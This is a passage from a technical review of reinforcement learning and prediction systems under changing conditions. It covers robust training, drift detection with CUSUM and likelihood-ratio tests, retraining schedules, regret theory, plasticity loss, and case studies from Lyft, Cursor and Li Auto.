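Suppose one policy scores 50, 40 and 15 at low, medium and high friction, and another scores 36, 34 and 32 (the numbers are invented). Domain randomization over the three levels selects the first policy, because its average is 35 and the other's is 34. A robust objective selects the second, because its worst score is 32 and the other's is 15. If friction is nearly always low, the robust policy scores 14 points lower most of the time in exchange for a higher score in the rare case of high friction. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that robust policies tend to be too conservative, and that some researchers use softer versions of the objective for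 this reason.

Both approaches work within limits. *SmallSatSim* (2026) tested domain randomization on simulated small satellites, varying thruster strength and external forces. Randomization raised the success rate under combined disturbances from 88.0 to 96.6 per cent with SAC, a common algorithm. The policy trained with PPO, another common algorithm, succeeded every time with or without randomization, so the choice of algorithm mattered more than randomization did. *DR-SAC* (2025) gave SAC a robust objective, and the resulting policy earned 35 per cent more reward than ordinary SAC when a pendulum's length changed by 20 per cent.

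### Choosing hard weather for a building controller

Training under random conditions can waste time on cases that would never occur. In *Active Reinforcement Learning for Robust Building Control*, Jang, Yan and colleagues (2024) looked for a better way to choose the training conditions. Their controller sets the heating and cooling temperatures of a simulated single-storey building every hour and is rewarded for low energy use and comfortable occupants. They wanted it to work well in Arizona's normal weather and also cope with extremes.

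Their method picks training weather about which the controller is uncertain. It repeats the controller's value estimate several times, switching off random parts of the neural network each time, and takes the variance of the results as the uncertainty u(φ). Here φ stands for the average temperature, humidity, sunshine, wind speed and wind direction. The method then adjusts φ step by step to increase

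u(φ) − c‖φ − φ₀‖

where φ₀ is normal weather and c sets the penalty for straying from it. Without a penalty or fixed limits, the search could end in impossible weather. The method also returns to earlier weather on which the controller's value estimates were poor.

Jang and colleagues tested the finished controllers in normal weather and in five extremes, including a hot drought, a humid heatwave and a cold snap. Their method did 9 per cent better than ordinary reinforcement learning in normal weather and 3 per cent better across all six conditions. It also reduced days with uncomfortable rooms by 15 per cent. Plain domain randomization did not beat ordinary training, and in normal weather it did clearly worse. They suspect that many of the random combinations were too unrealistic for the controller to learn anything useful from them.

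The 3 per cent average includes the 9 per cent gain in normal weather, so the average gain in the extremes must have been below 3 per cent. The method was designed to protect against extreme weather but helped most in normal weather, although it significantly beat every alternative in three of the five extremes. This was an easy kind of change to handle because the controller could measure the outdoor weather.

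To approximate the move from simulation to a real building, Jang and colleagues ran the same controllers in a version of the simulator that calculated every 15 minutes instead of every hour. The ordinary controller's reward fell by 8.5 per cent, and their own controller's fell by 3.1 per cent. This suggests that training on hard weather also prepared their controller for small errors in the simulated physics, but a real building would differ from the original simulator much more than the finer version does.

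### Where broad training stops helping

The benefit of robust training shrinks as conditions move away from normal. Under the mildest changes that Chen and colleagues tested, the robust methods scored 10.3 points higher than the standard ones, on a scale where 100 is a reference level of good performance. Under the strongest changes, they scored only 5.1 points higher. Behdin and colleagues likewise see broad training as a good start that can't replace learning in service.

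Designers also have to guess which kind of change will occur, and a method's stated purpose is a poor guide to which changes it handles best. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, a method designed to withstand false sensor readings also handled distorted actions best. Domain randomization did best when the physics changed or actions took effect late. Methods that learn from fixed data mostly gained little over the standard algorithms they build on, possibly because the data didn't cover the test conditions.

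Covering more conditions makes the task harder to learn. When Dulac-Arnold and colleagues varied the physics during training, wider ranges slowed learning on all four tasks. They also trained agents with delays, noise, faulty sensors and changing physics together, each at a mild level that had done little harm by itself. The humanoid's score fell from 934 to 103, even though they tested the agent under the same conditions it had trained in. These algorithms date from before 2020 and had no special protection, so current ones may do better. But the recent results for combined changes suggest the difficulty remains.

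Even with unlimited training, a fixed policy can't act correctly in two conditions that look the same but require different actions. Suppose a valve should be 20 per cent open when a heat exchanger is clean and 40 per cent open when it is clogged. A policy that uses only the current temperature may settle on 30 per cent, which is wrong in both cases. Adding worse clogging to the training would move the setting further from what a clean exchanger needs. A sensor that measures the clogging would solve the problem. So would a policy that also uses a record of how the temperature responded to its recent actions, if its training included exchangers in a similar state.

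## How can a system detect change and adapt to it?

A controller without a sensor for clogging in a heat exchanger can detect it only from data the plant already records. The signals worth monitoring depend on the system's task.

- *Inputs* are available immediately and need no correct answers. Comparing this week's inputs with the training data can reveal new words, new users or colder weather. The comparison misses concept drift, as when the news reader starts planning holidays while the articles stay the same. It can also raise an alarm over a harmless change, like the change in brightness that barely affected the battery-inserting robot.
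- *Errors* are the most direct evidence that a predictor is out of date, but nobody can count them before the correct answers arrive.
- *Reward* reaches a reinforcement learner at every step. It also rises and falls with sales, holidays and the weather, and a faulty sensor can keep it looking normal.

If a shop waits seven days before it records "no purchase", an alarm that relies on those records comes at least seven days late. A shorter delay doesn't always help, though. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) tested a system that can respond to drift by retraining, alerting a person or returning to an earlier model. When correct answers arrived sooner, the system's net utility rose on one group of data streams but fell on another stream. The fall may be because a system with fresher answers also reacts to more false signals.

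### Adding up small deviations

A single unusual reading is weak evidence of a change, but many readings that deviate slightly in the same direction are good evidence. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed the *cumulative sum* rule, or CUSUM, which adds up such deviations. It requires the normal mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ of the monitored quantity.

1. Express each new reading x_t as a number of standard deviations from normal: z_t = (x_t − μ₀)/σ.
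2. Subtract an allowance k, add the result to the running sum, and set the sum to zero if it would be negative: S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k).
3. Raise an alarm when S_t exceeds a threshold h.

With k = 0.5, readings of 0.2, 1.4, 0.9 and 2.1 give sums of 0, 0.9, 1.3 and 2.9. In normal conditions, each reading lowers the sum by 0.5 on average, so it keeps returning to zero. After an upward shift of one standard deviation, each reading raises the sum by 0.5 on average, and it reaches 5 after about ten readings. A second sum, which uses −z_t, detects decreases.

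The averages below are for the two sums together, with k = 0.5 and independent, normally distributed readings. They come from standard tables, except for the last row, which comes from a common approximation.

| Rule | Readings until a false alarm | Readings to detect a shift of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Any single reading more than 3σ from normal | 370 | 44 |
| CUSUM, h = 4 | 168 | 8.4 |
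| CUSUM, h = 5 | 465 | 10.4 |
| CUSUM, h = 8 | about 9,600 | about 16 |

Raising the threshold from 5 to 8 delays detection by about six readings and makes false alarms about 20 times rarer. At the cooling plants, which recorded data every five minutes, a threshold of 5 would produce a false alarm about every 39 hours for each measurement. With separate alarms on 50 independent measurements, there would be a false alarm roughly every 47 minutes. Real temperature readings also resemble the ones just before them, which makes false alarms even more frequent. Small shifts take much longer to detect. With a threshold of 5, detecting a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation takes 139 readings on average.

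An *adaptive window* can detect change without a known normal mean. It keeps a stretch of recent data, compares the averages before and after each possible split, and drops the older part if the averages differ by more than chance would explain. While nothing changes, the window grows and its average becomes more precise.

Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, use a similar comparison, the generalized likelihood ratio test. For n readings with noise variance σ² and a split after reading k, it computes

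GLR_k = [k(m₁ − m)² + (n − k)(m₂ − m)²] / (2σ²)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the averages before and after the split, and m is the average of all n readings. The test raises an alarm if any split gives a value of at least log(n^1.5/δ_F), where δ_F is the target probability of a false alarm over the whole run. For a run of 50,000 steps, Gerogiannis and colleagues set δ_F at about 0.45 per cent. At that setting, if 100 readings precede a shift of one standard deviation, the test would typically need about 35 more to detect it. It is slower than CUSUM because it has to estimate both means from the data and is set to allow far fewer false alarms.

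### Following a moving average

A system can also adjust a little after every reading, without any alarm. The simplest example is a running estimate m_t of a quantity whose true mean μ_t rises by δ per step. Each reading is x_t = μ_t + ε_t, where ε_t is independent noise with variance σ². The estimate moves a fraction α of the way towards each new reading:

m_t = m_{t−1} + α(x_t − m_{t−1})

Writing e_t = μ_t − m_t for the error and substituting gives

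e_t = (1 − α)(e_{t−1} + δ) − αε_t

After a while the average error stops changing. Calling it the lag L, we get L = (1 − α)(L + δ), and therefore

L = (1 − α)δ/α

The variance v of the error also settles, at a value where v = (1 − α)²v + α²σ², so

v = ασ²/(2 − α)

A small α averages out the noise but leaves the estimate far behind the true mean, while a large α keeps up but follows the noise. The mean squared error is L² + v. For small α this is close to δ²/α² + ασ²/2, which is lowest at

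α = (4δ²/σ²)^(1/3)

For δ = 0.001 and σ = 1, the best α is about 0.016.

| α | Lag | Standard deviation of the error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| 0.005 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 0.016 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

An estimate that was exactly right when it was frozen is off by 1 after 1,000 steps, about nine times the error of the best running estimate. For the first 109 steps, however, the frozen estimate is more accurate because it has no noise, so updating too soon can be worse than waiting.

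The best α also depends on the drift rate, which nobody knows in advance. If drift is eight times as fast, the best α is four times as large, and even with that α the error doubles. A small α is also slow to recover from a sudden jump. With an α of 0.016, a tenth of the jump still remains in the error after 143 steps. Some systems therefore update slowly in quiet periods and use an alarm to trigger faster updates.

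### When to retrain

Updating an average costs practically nothing, whereas retraining a large model takes computing time and someone has to check the result. If each retraining costs c, and every day of age adds g to the daily loss from an outdated model, retraining every D days costs on average

c/D + gD/2

per day. This is lowest at D = √(2c/g). If retraining costs $500 and each day of age adds $10 to the daily loss, the best interval is ten days. Retraining at four times the price would only double the interval.

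A schedule like this is simple to run, like the nightly training of the hotel's valve controller, and it works well for steady drift but poorly for sudden jumps. When customers started stockpiling in March 2020, a grocer on a ten-day schedule would have waited five days on average for the next retraining, and the new model would still have learned mostly from older data. An alarm can start retraining sooner, but each false alarm causes an unnecessary retraining and may replace a good model with one trained on too little data.

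Some newer methods learn when to update a model. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) describes one of them, AMUSE, by Chislett and colleagues. AMUSE trains in a simulated drifting environment to learn when an update is worth its operating cost. How well a policy trained this way works depends on how closely the simulated drift resembles the real drift.

Avoiding unnecessary retraining doesn't guarantee a better result. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* used five data streams with changes inserted at known points. On all five, the system with three responses retrained less often than a binary policy before the first inserted change, but its net utility was equal or better on only one. Some of the early retraining may have been justified, because the streams already contained real drift.

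### When to pause

The case for waiting also applies to policies. In *Pausing Policy Learning in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Jin and colleagues (2024) study an agent that forecasts how valuable each action will be at its next update and uses that forecast to train its policy. The agent alternates between updating the policy and holding it fixed, acting and collecting data throughout. In their 30-second example, it updates for ten seconds, holds for three, updates for four, holds for eight and then updates again.

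They illustrate the problem with a user who will switch her preference from one item to another at an unknown time. Suppose the period lasts 100 days and a recommender shifts its suggestions steadily from the old item to the new one. It shows the wrong item on about 34 days whether she switches on day 20 or day 80. A recommender that keeps suggesting the old item is wrong on 80 days if she switches on day 20, but on only 20 days if she switches on day 80. The best pace depends on when the change comes, which more data about the past may not reveal.

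Lee and colleagues prove a tighter upper limit on the agent's loss when it sometimes pauses its updates than when it updates continuously. They also report higher rewards with pauses in three simulated environments, which matters because a tighter limit doesn't prove a smaller loss. Their agent acts on forecasts, and a pause can prevent the harm of updating towards a wrong one. An agent that only responds to changes it has already met may benefit less from pausing.

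### Adapting without changing any weights

A policy with a memory can adapt even if its weights are frozen. Take the valve that should be 20 per cent open when the heat exchanger is clean and 40 per cent open when it is clogged. Assume that opening it a little further cools the air by 1.0 degree if the exchanger is clean and by 0.6 degrees if it is clogged, and that the measurements have a standard deviation of 0.4. By Bayes' rule, each observed cooling y changes the log odds that the exchanger is clean by

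log [p(y | clean) / p(y | clogged)]

Each observation moves the log odds toward the correct answer by 0.5 on average. If the odds start even, ten observations typically raise them to about 150 to 1 (e⁵ ≈ 148). The policy can then choose the right setting without any change to its parameters.

A network can learn this calculation, so engineers don't have to program it. They give the network a record of recent observations and actions, or an internal state that it carries from step to step, and train it in many conditions without telling it which one applies. Reward is higher when the network's actions suit the current condition, so training favours networks that infer the condition from past observations and actions.

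The method adapts within minutes, but mainly to conditions similar to those in training. It also needs to take actions that provide evidence of changes. For example, a controller that never moves a valve gets no evidence about clogging. After a change, old observations in memory can mislead the policy until they drop out or lose influence.

*Meta-learning* methods prepare a model before deployment so that it can adjust to a new situation with very little data, sometimes by changing its weights. *Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes* (2026) cites several from 2018 and 2019. Hamadanian and colleagues point out that these methods need access to the environments before deployment, which operators of a live system may not have.

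### A framework for live systems

Hamadanian and colleagues designed a framework for systems that have to learn new conditions while they serve users. It has four parts:

- An *environment detector* identifies the present conditions from a few features that the system's designer selects.
- The agent explores intensively once for each new environment and then mostly uses what it has learned.
- A separate policy, or *expert*, handles each environment, so training in one doesn't overwrite what another has learned.
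- A *safety monitor* hands control to a simple default policy when the system enters a dangerous state, and returns control once the danger has passed.

The first test used the simulated proxy that sends duplicate requests when an answer is late. Every half second, the agent either chooses one of six waiting times between 3 and 300 milliseconds or turns duplicates off. Its reward is minus the 95th percentile of the response times, the time within which 95 per cent of jobs finish. If any server's queue exceeds 50 jobs, the safety monitor stops all duplicates until every queue is below three. Without this rule, queues could grow indefinitely while the agent explored.

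The detector used the arrival rate and size of jobs. When the traffic pattern changed slowly compared with the time an agent needed to learn, separate experts did much better than a single policy, even one that received the same features as inputs. When the pattern changed 1,000 times as fast, a single policy with these features did as well as the experts, because it saw every pattern during the same stretch of training. A detector error rate of 10 per cent did not reduce the experts' performance.

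More realistic tests used two workloads of recorded traffic. In the first, traffic changed smoothly over the day, and the framework did 22 per cent better on average than a single policy that kept learning, and up to twice as well. The single policy had explored while traffic was moderate and made only small adjustments afterwards, so it never properly learned to handle very light or heavy traffic. In the second workload, busy and idle periods alternated abruptly. The single policy did well in busy periods but badly in idle ones, because the much larger penalties in busy periods dominated its training.

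A general-purpose change detector failed on both workloads. It learned a model of the environment and reported a change whenever the model's predictions became poor. The recorded traffic was so variable that the detector reported changes constantly, and the abrupt changes came faster than its assumptions allowed. Hamadanian and colleagues' own detector worked because they knew which features mattered, so the results may not apply to systems whose designers don't know what will change.

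They also applied the framework to simulated video streaming. A server sends each piece of a video at one of several bitrates, and its reward is

q_t − |q_t − q_{t−1}| − μ max(0, S_t/c_t − b_t)

Here q_t is the bitrate, S_t is the size of the piece, c_t is the connection speed and b_t is the number of seconds of video buffered. The formula rewards high quality and penalizes changes in quality and pauses in playback. For example, with μ = 4, if the quality drops from 4 to 3 and the video stops for half a second, the reward is 3 − 1 − 2 = 0.

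The simulation switched between five groups of users with different connections. Separate experts did about as well as policies trained for each group in advance, and better than an established rule based only on how much video the viewer had buffered. A single learned policy did not beat that rule, so learning helped only when the system also dealt with the changes.

### How good can adaptation get?

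*Dynamic regret* measures how much reward a learner misses compared with always making the best choice for the conditions of the moment:

R_T = Σ (f*_t − f_t(π_t))

The sum runs over T steps, where f*_t is the best expected reward at step t and f_t(π_t) is the expected reward of the policy the learner used. If the best policy would earn 1.0 at every step and the learner earns 0.9, regret grows by 0.1 per step. Because the benchmark changes with the environment, a learner can accumulate regret even while it keeps improving.

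Much of the theory concerns *bandits*, problems in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and observes only the reward of the option it picked. In 2014, Besbes, Gur and Zeevi analysed how regret in bandits depends on the total amount of change. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, give the best achievable growth rates for bandits and several other settings. Apart from constants and logarithms, regret grows as the smaller of

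√(LT) and Δ^(1/3) T^(2/3) + √T

L is one plus the number of changes, and Δ is the sum, over all steps, of the largest change in any policy's expected reward. √(LT) is usually smaller when there are few changes, however large, while the other expression is usually smaller when small changes happen constantly.

The running estimate shows where these exponents come from. Its best possible error is proportional to the cube root of the drift per step. If a total change Δ is spread evenly over T steps, the drift per step is Δ/T. If regret is proportional to the error, total regret over T steps scales as T × (Δ/T)^(1/3) = Δ^(1/3) T^(2/3). For the earlier drift of 0.001 per step, this gives a regret of about 0.1 per step, close to the error of 0.11, although the theory leaves out constants.

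Under steady drift, therefore, a learner's average regret per step doesn't shrink, however long it runs. But if the total change has a limit, a good learner's average regret goes to zero. *PEARL* (2026), which deals with users whose preferences partly change, proves that the regret of a policy that never updates grows in proportion to time, so its average regret doesn't go to zero.

A learner that has settled on one option receives no data about the others, so even if it keeps updating, it must also explore to detect when a rejected option has become the best. *PEARL* shows that no fixed rate of exploration is ideal both when preferences are stable and when some have changed. A high rate loses rewards in stable periods, and a low rate delays recovery after a change. The paper proposes exploring more with users whose recent behaviour the model predicted badly.

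### A change test that hardly ever goes off

Researchers already knew that a learner could achieve these growth rates with advance information about the number or size of the changes. In 2021, Wei and Luo presented MASTER, a method designed to achieve them without that information. It is a *black-box* method, meaning it can wrap around many different learning algorithms. MASTER runs copies of the algorithm over periods of many different lengths. One test restarts everything if a copy earns much more than the current estimates allow, which suggests that some option has improved. Another does so if actual rewards fall far below the estimates.

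Gerogiannis and colleagues calculated how long a run must be before these tests can trigger. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the two sides of each comparison can differ by at most 1. The thresholds contain large constants and logarithms that keep them above 1 in short runs, so the tests cannot trigger. Gerogiannis and colleagues conclude that detection needs at least 1.24 billion steps, or 39 years at one decision per second. This figure fits the test for improvements. The threshold in their formula for the other test is a third as high, so by the same calculation that test could trigger after roughly 80 million steps. With the settings that Wei and Luo proposed, even a choice between two options requires at least 143 billion steps by the 2024 paper's count.

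MASTER's guarantee has a similar problem. No learner can lose more than 1 per step, so a limit on regret is informative only if it is less than the number of steps, T. MASTER's limit is higher than T for runs of up to 400 trillion steps. Wei and Luo's claim concerned the rate at which regret grows, which large constants don't affect, but an engineer would need to know the constants.

In April 2026 the same group challenged MASTER's proof itself. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026) report in *DARLING* that the proof uses an unconditional probability where it needs a conditional one. They don't know of a way to repair it. If they are right, MASTER's guarantee is unproven, though not necessarily false. They have also developed rival methods, so an independent check would be valuable.

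Gerogiannis and colleagues' alternative for bandits combines an ordinary learning algorithm with scheduled forced exploration and the generalized likelihood ratio test. The algorithm restarts whenever the test detects a change. In simulations of 50,000 steps with about 9, 76 or 660 sudden changes, this method had lower regret than its competitors, and the difference was largest when changes were rare.

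The forced exploration may have contributed little to these results. With ten options to test, rounds of exploration before the first restart are about 165,000 steps apart under the published formula, which is longer than the whole simulation. In the experiments with a finite number of options, the detector also monitored the options that the algorithm chose on its own, and these observations probably triggered most of the alarms.

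Gerogiannis and colleagues also tested their method on gradual drift. They compared it with a method that gives more weight to recent data and was given the true amount of change in each run. When drift was slowest, the weighting method's regret was 7.3 times that of their method in one type of problem and 3.4 times in another. Under faster drift, the weighting method did better in two of the three types of problem. Slow drift leaves the environment nearly stable for long periods, so an occasional restart is enough, but fast drift can make the estimates wrong before the test has enough evidence to raise an alarm.

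Extending the idea from bandits to full reinforcement learning is harder because a change may affect only a state that the agent rarely visits. *DARLING* therefore schedules whole episodes of random actions and monitors the rewards and transitions they produce. This works in a simulation, but the operators of a cooling plant or a hotel could hardly permit it. The paper also proves that with sudden changes, the minimum regret of any algorithm grows with the square root of the number of changes, so four times as many changes roughly double it.

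### The cost of updating after one local change

Even a learner that knows exactly what has changed may need a lot of computation to work out the consequences. Changing one action's outcome can make the next state more valuable, and this can alter the best action in almost every other state. Papadimitriou and Peng (2023), in *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, consider the smallest possible change, which moves probability from one outcome of a single action to another. They prove that keeping an estimate of the best achievable value up to date takes, in the worst case, almost

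S × A × H

operations per change, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in an episode. With a million states, ten actions and 100 steps, that is about a billion operations for two altered probabilities. This holds even if the estimate only has to distinguish a best value of at least H/4 from one of at most H/100.

The proof assumes the strong exponential time hypothesis, which is widely accepted but unproven. Roughly, the hypothesis is that no algorithm for a classic logic problem is substantially faster than trying every combination in the hardest cases. The result also applies to the worst case, and the effects of real changes often stay local. Still, it supports restarting learning after a large change, since updating the old solution may take nearly as much work as solving the problem again.

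Accounting for a new action takes much less computation than accounting for a change to an existing one. Papadimitriou and Peng show that the amount of computation needed to add an action depends on the length of an episode and the required accuracy, but not on the number of states. A new action cannot lower the best achievable value, but a change to an existing one can. A delivery company might therefore be able to add a new road to its planner more easily than it can account for a change in traffic on an old one.

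### Keeping what it has learned

Restarting a network is meant to discard old knowledge, but continued training can also do this unintentionally. The network's skills all share the same weights, so an update that reduces errors on today's data may increase errors on last month's. This is called *forgetting*, and it matters most when old conditions return, as winter does for a building controller.

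The usual remedy is to mix stored older examples with the new ones. Li and colleagues updated language models every month and found that this helped with mathematics but made predictions worse on newer subjects.

A reinforcement learner has to choose its stored examples just as carefully. Hamadanian and colleagues compared four ways of storing experience from the proxy. In one test, a new traffic pattern appeared after two others had alternated for a long time. In another, a known pattern disappeared for a long time and then returned.

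| Stored experience | New pattern appears late | Known pattern returns after a long absence |
|---|---|---|
| Small store of recent data | Forgets the older patterns | Forgets the absent pattern |
| Large store of nearly everything | Learns the new pattern poorly | Favours the common patterns |
| Half recent, half from the large store | Best of the four | Retains the absent pattern poorly |
| Equal share for each pattern | Worse than the half-and-half mixture | Best of the four |

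Most of this is explained by the proportions of old and new data in each sample. If the system has stored 99 hours of old traffic and one hour of new traffic, a random sample contains only 1 per cent new data. Taking half of each sample from recent data fixes that, but a pattern that has been absent for months then appears only in the other half, where it may be rare. Separate experts avoided the problem because each trained only on its own pattern, but they can't share what they learn, so each new expert has to learn from scratch.

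### Losing the ability to learn

Long training can also reduce a network's ability to learn anything new, even if it has no old skills to preserve. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, published in *Nature* in 2024, Dohare and colleagues measured this *plasticity loss* with a long series of tasks made from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In each task, the same network had to learn to distinguish two new kinds of object. Its accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about the same as that of a simple linear model. Forgetting can't explain the decline, because each test covered only the task the network had just learned.

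One cause is that some units in the network stop responding to any input. A unit whose output is always zero has no effect on the error, so training no longer changes it, and the network has fewer working units for each new task. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, regularly gives new random weights to a small fraction of the units that contribute least. Networks trained this way kept their ability to learn, while those trained with standard methods gradually lost it. A deployed network that is updated often may therefore cope well with its first few changes but less well with later ones.

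Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, tested remedies for plasticity loss by training agents on three simulated control tasks with different amounts of noise added to the observations and actions. Methods that preserve plasticity made learning more reliable on the two harder tasks, and they helped more as the observations became noisier. One of these methods, resetting, gives the network fresh weights at intervals. Combining resets with layer normalization, which keeps the signals inside a network on a similar scale, did worse than resets alone at every level of observation noise.

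Plasticity loss was greatest early in training, so it can affect systems long before their 2,000th task. In the hardest conditions, though, the main cause of failure was temporal-difference learning rather than gradual plasticity loss. In temporal-difference learning, a network trains on its own estimates of future reward, so errors in those estimates can reinforce each other. Noise also differs from drift, and the experiments don't show how well the remedies work when conditions keep changing. In a live system, a network reset to fresh weights also performs badly until it has relearned its task, so an older copy would have to stay in control in the meantime.

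## What have reinforcement learners gained by learning in service?

Most reinforcement learners in commercial use don't learn continuously. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, companies confine the method to one narrow component of a larger system, and many papers labelled "real-world" report only simulations or tests on past data. Meta trains its bidding policy offline on logged data because mistakes in live auctions are costly. The ride-hailing company Lyft and the code editor Cursor have let their systems learn in service and published the results.

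### What a driver's position is worth

Every few seconds, Lyft matches the open ride requests with the available drivers. Sending each rider the nearest driver can make the total wait longer. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, give an example in which driver B is two minutes from a rider and driver A is three minutes away. If B takes this rider, a second rider who appears a moment later waits ten minutes for A. Swapping the drivers cuts the total wait from 12 minutes to 8.

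Lyft gives each possible match between a rider and a driver a weight. It then picks the set of matches with the highest total weight, using each rider and driver at most once. Reinforcement learning supplies the weights, which account for where a trip leaves the driver as well as what it pays.

The state s combines a driver's location and the time with local supply and demand. Its value V(s) is what an average available driver in that state can expect to earn over the next few hours. If one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 a.m. goes on to earn $300 and another earns $150, the value is $225. After each match, the system updates the value by temporal-difference learning:

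V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γ^d V(s′) − V(s)]

Here r is the fare, d the length of the trip, s′ the destination and α the step size. While a driver waits, r is zero and the value shrinks a little every four seconds.

Suppose a trip from Oakland pays $45 and ends in San Francisco, where the value is $210. Ignoring the discount, the bracket is 45 + 210 − 225 = 30, so with α = 0.01 the value of Oakland rises by 30 cents. Apart from a correction for cancellations, the bracket is also the weight of the match. A trip that pays $30 but ends where the value is $230 has a weight of 35, so the system ranks the lower-fare trip higher for this driver.

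Earlier ride-hailing systems learned such values offline and then kept them fixed for about a week. Lyft's values change with the market. In Miami they rose above the previous week's level on New Year's Eve, when demand was high and drivers were scarce, and returned to that level a few days later. Azagirre and colleagues built the values from simple factors such as area and time of day. They considered neural networks too opaque for a system this important.

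### Switching the algorithm on and off

An ordinary A/B test can't measure a change like this because both groups of riders depend on the same drivers. If half of the riders get the new matching, it moves drivers around the city, which changes the control group's results too.

Lyft instead ran *switchback tests* for a month in 2021. Like the trials at the cooling plants, these alternate between two algorithms, and everyone in a region gets the same one at any given time. Lyft chose the algorithm for one period at random, used the other in the next period, and reversed the schedule in the second week, so that each hour of the week ran under both algorithms. Azagirre and colleagues discarded the data around each switch. The new matching took two to three hours to show its full effect, because it could move drivers only by giving them trips in the right direction. Measuring that effect requires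 periods of more than four hours, which leaves fewer comparisons per week and makes the test longer.

With the learned weights, the share of requests for which Lyft found no driver fell by 13 per cent. Rider cancellations fell by 3 per cent, and the share of rides with a five-star rating rose by 1 per cent. Using internal models, Lyft estimates that these improvements bring in more than $30 million in additional revenue a year.

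These figures don't show how much Lyft gained from learning in service. In the control periods, the older matching algorithm ran without any driver values, so the test measures the combined effect of using far-sighted weights and continuing to update them. Because much of the pattern in the values repeats daily and weekly, a table of values learned once and then frozen might have achieved a good part of the 13 per cent, but Lyft's published tests did not include one.

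### Learning from the Tab key

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit after every keystroke or cursor movement. The user accepts a suggestion by pressing Tab. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a post written with Jackson and Kravtsov, explains the training with a simplified reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

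0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only if p is above 25 per cent, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing.

Cursor updates the model with a *policy gradient*, which makes actions more or less likely according to the reward they earned:

∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a|s, θ) · R(s, a)]

J is the average reward, and π(a|s, θ) is the probability of action a in situation s for a model with parameters θ. The average E has to be taken over actions that the current model chose. Suppose the model showed a certain kind of suggestion 90 per cent of the time before an update and 45 per cent after it. The old data then contain twice as many of these suggestions as the current model would produce, which distorts the next update. Other companies record the probability of each action and correct for the difference, but these corrections get noisy as the old and new models diverge. Cursor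 instead collects fresh data after each update. Releasing a new version and gathering the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model makes 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accept them at a 28 per cent higher rate. For the same number of requests, users therefore accept about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the gain is that they have fewer unwanted ones to reject. If they previously accepted 30 out of 100, they now accept 30 out of 79, and the number of unwanted suggestions falls from 70 to 49.

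The reward was designed to achieve this, but learning in service isn't necessarily required. A frozen filter that hides weak suggestions might achieve part of it. According to Jain, GitHub's rival product Copilot had one in 2022 that skipped any suggestion with a score below 15 per cent. A better model can also raise acceptance: GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports a 12 per cent higher acceptance rate from a new custom model. GitHub also uses reinforcement learning for its edit suggestions, but the reward comes from an automatic grader that scores suggestions on stored code.

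### A coding agent with a new version every five hours

In March 2026 Cursor described a similar approach for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues), Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions in each cycle, converts users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if the tests show no significant decline. Each cycle takes about five hours.

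In A/B tests with Composer 1.5, the rate at which the agent's edits stayed in the code rose by 2.28 per cent. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent and response times by 10.3 per cent. The post gives no margins of error and doesn't describe the version used for comparison.

Cursor trains on live data mainly because simulated users differ from real ones, not because of drift. Composer learns mostly in simulated programming environments, and Jackson and colleagues explain that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Training with real users removes that mismatch, and would do so even if programmers' habits never changed. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes that later version's improvements to larger-scale training, more complex simulated environments and new learning methods.

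### Separating adaptation from everything else

A system that starts learning in service often gets a better objective, more training and more recent data at the same time. To separate their effects, a company could run the live learner alongside copies of it frozen at successive dates, each on a random share of the traffic. They would share the same design and objective, so neither could explain a difference in performance. In a stable environment, a copy frozen after learning has levelled off should keep up with the live learner. If there is drift, each copy should fall further behind as it ages. Behdin and colleagues made this comparison with their rusting pendulum, but the reports from Lyft and Cursor include no similar comparison.

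While the learner is still improving, a frozen copy falls behind even without drift, because it has had less training. The test therefore needs another copy that keeps training on additional data from before the freeze. Suppose the frozen copy earns 0.50 per step, the copy trained on more old data 0.53 and the live learner 0.60. More training would then account for 0.03 of the gain and recent data for 0.07. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) uses a related control for agents that revise their own stored skills. One version makes the same model calls as the learning agent but never installs an update, which shows whether the extra computation alone has any effect.

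The test would be easy for Cursor to run. By a standard rule of thumb, detecting a rise in the acceptance rate from 30 to 30.3 per cent takes about 370,000 suggestions per group, or somewhat more because suggestions to the same user are not independent. The test would be harder for Lyft, which would have to switch whole regions between live and frozen values and would probably be looking for a smaller effect than the one it spent a month measuring.

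### Two field tests that come closer

Li Auto, a Chinese carmaker, uses a model to rank potential customers for its sales staff. *SalesLoop* (Zhang, 2026) describes a test in two provinces. In each province, staff were randomly assigned to two groups that started with the same model. One group's model was updated monthly for 160 days, and the other's was not. Staff with the updated model secured 4.7 per cent more orders in one province (2,142 against 2,046) and 8.7 per cent more in the other (2,653 against 2,441).

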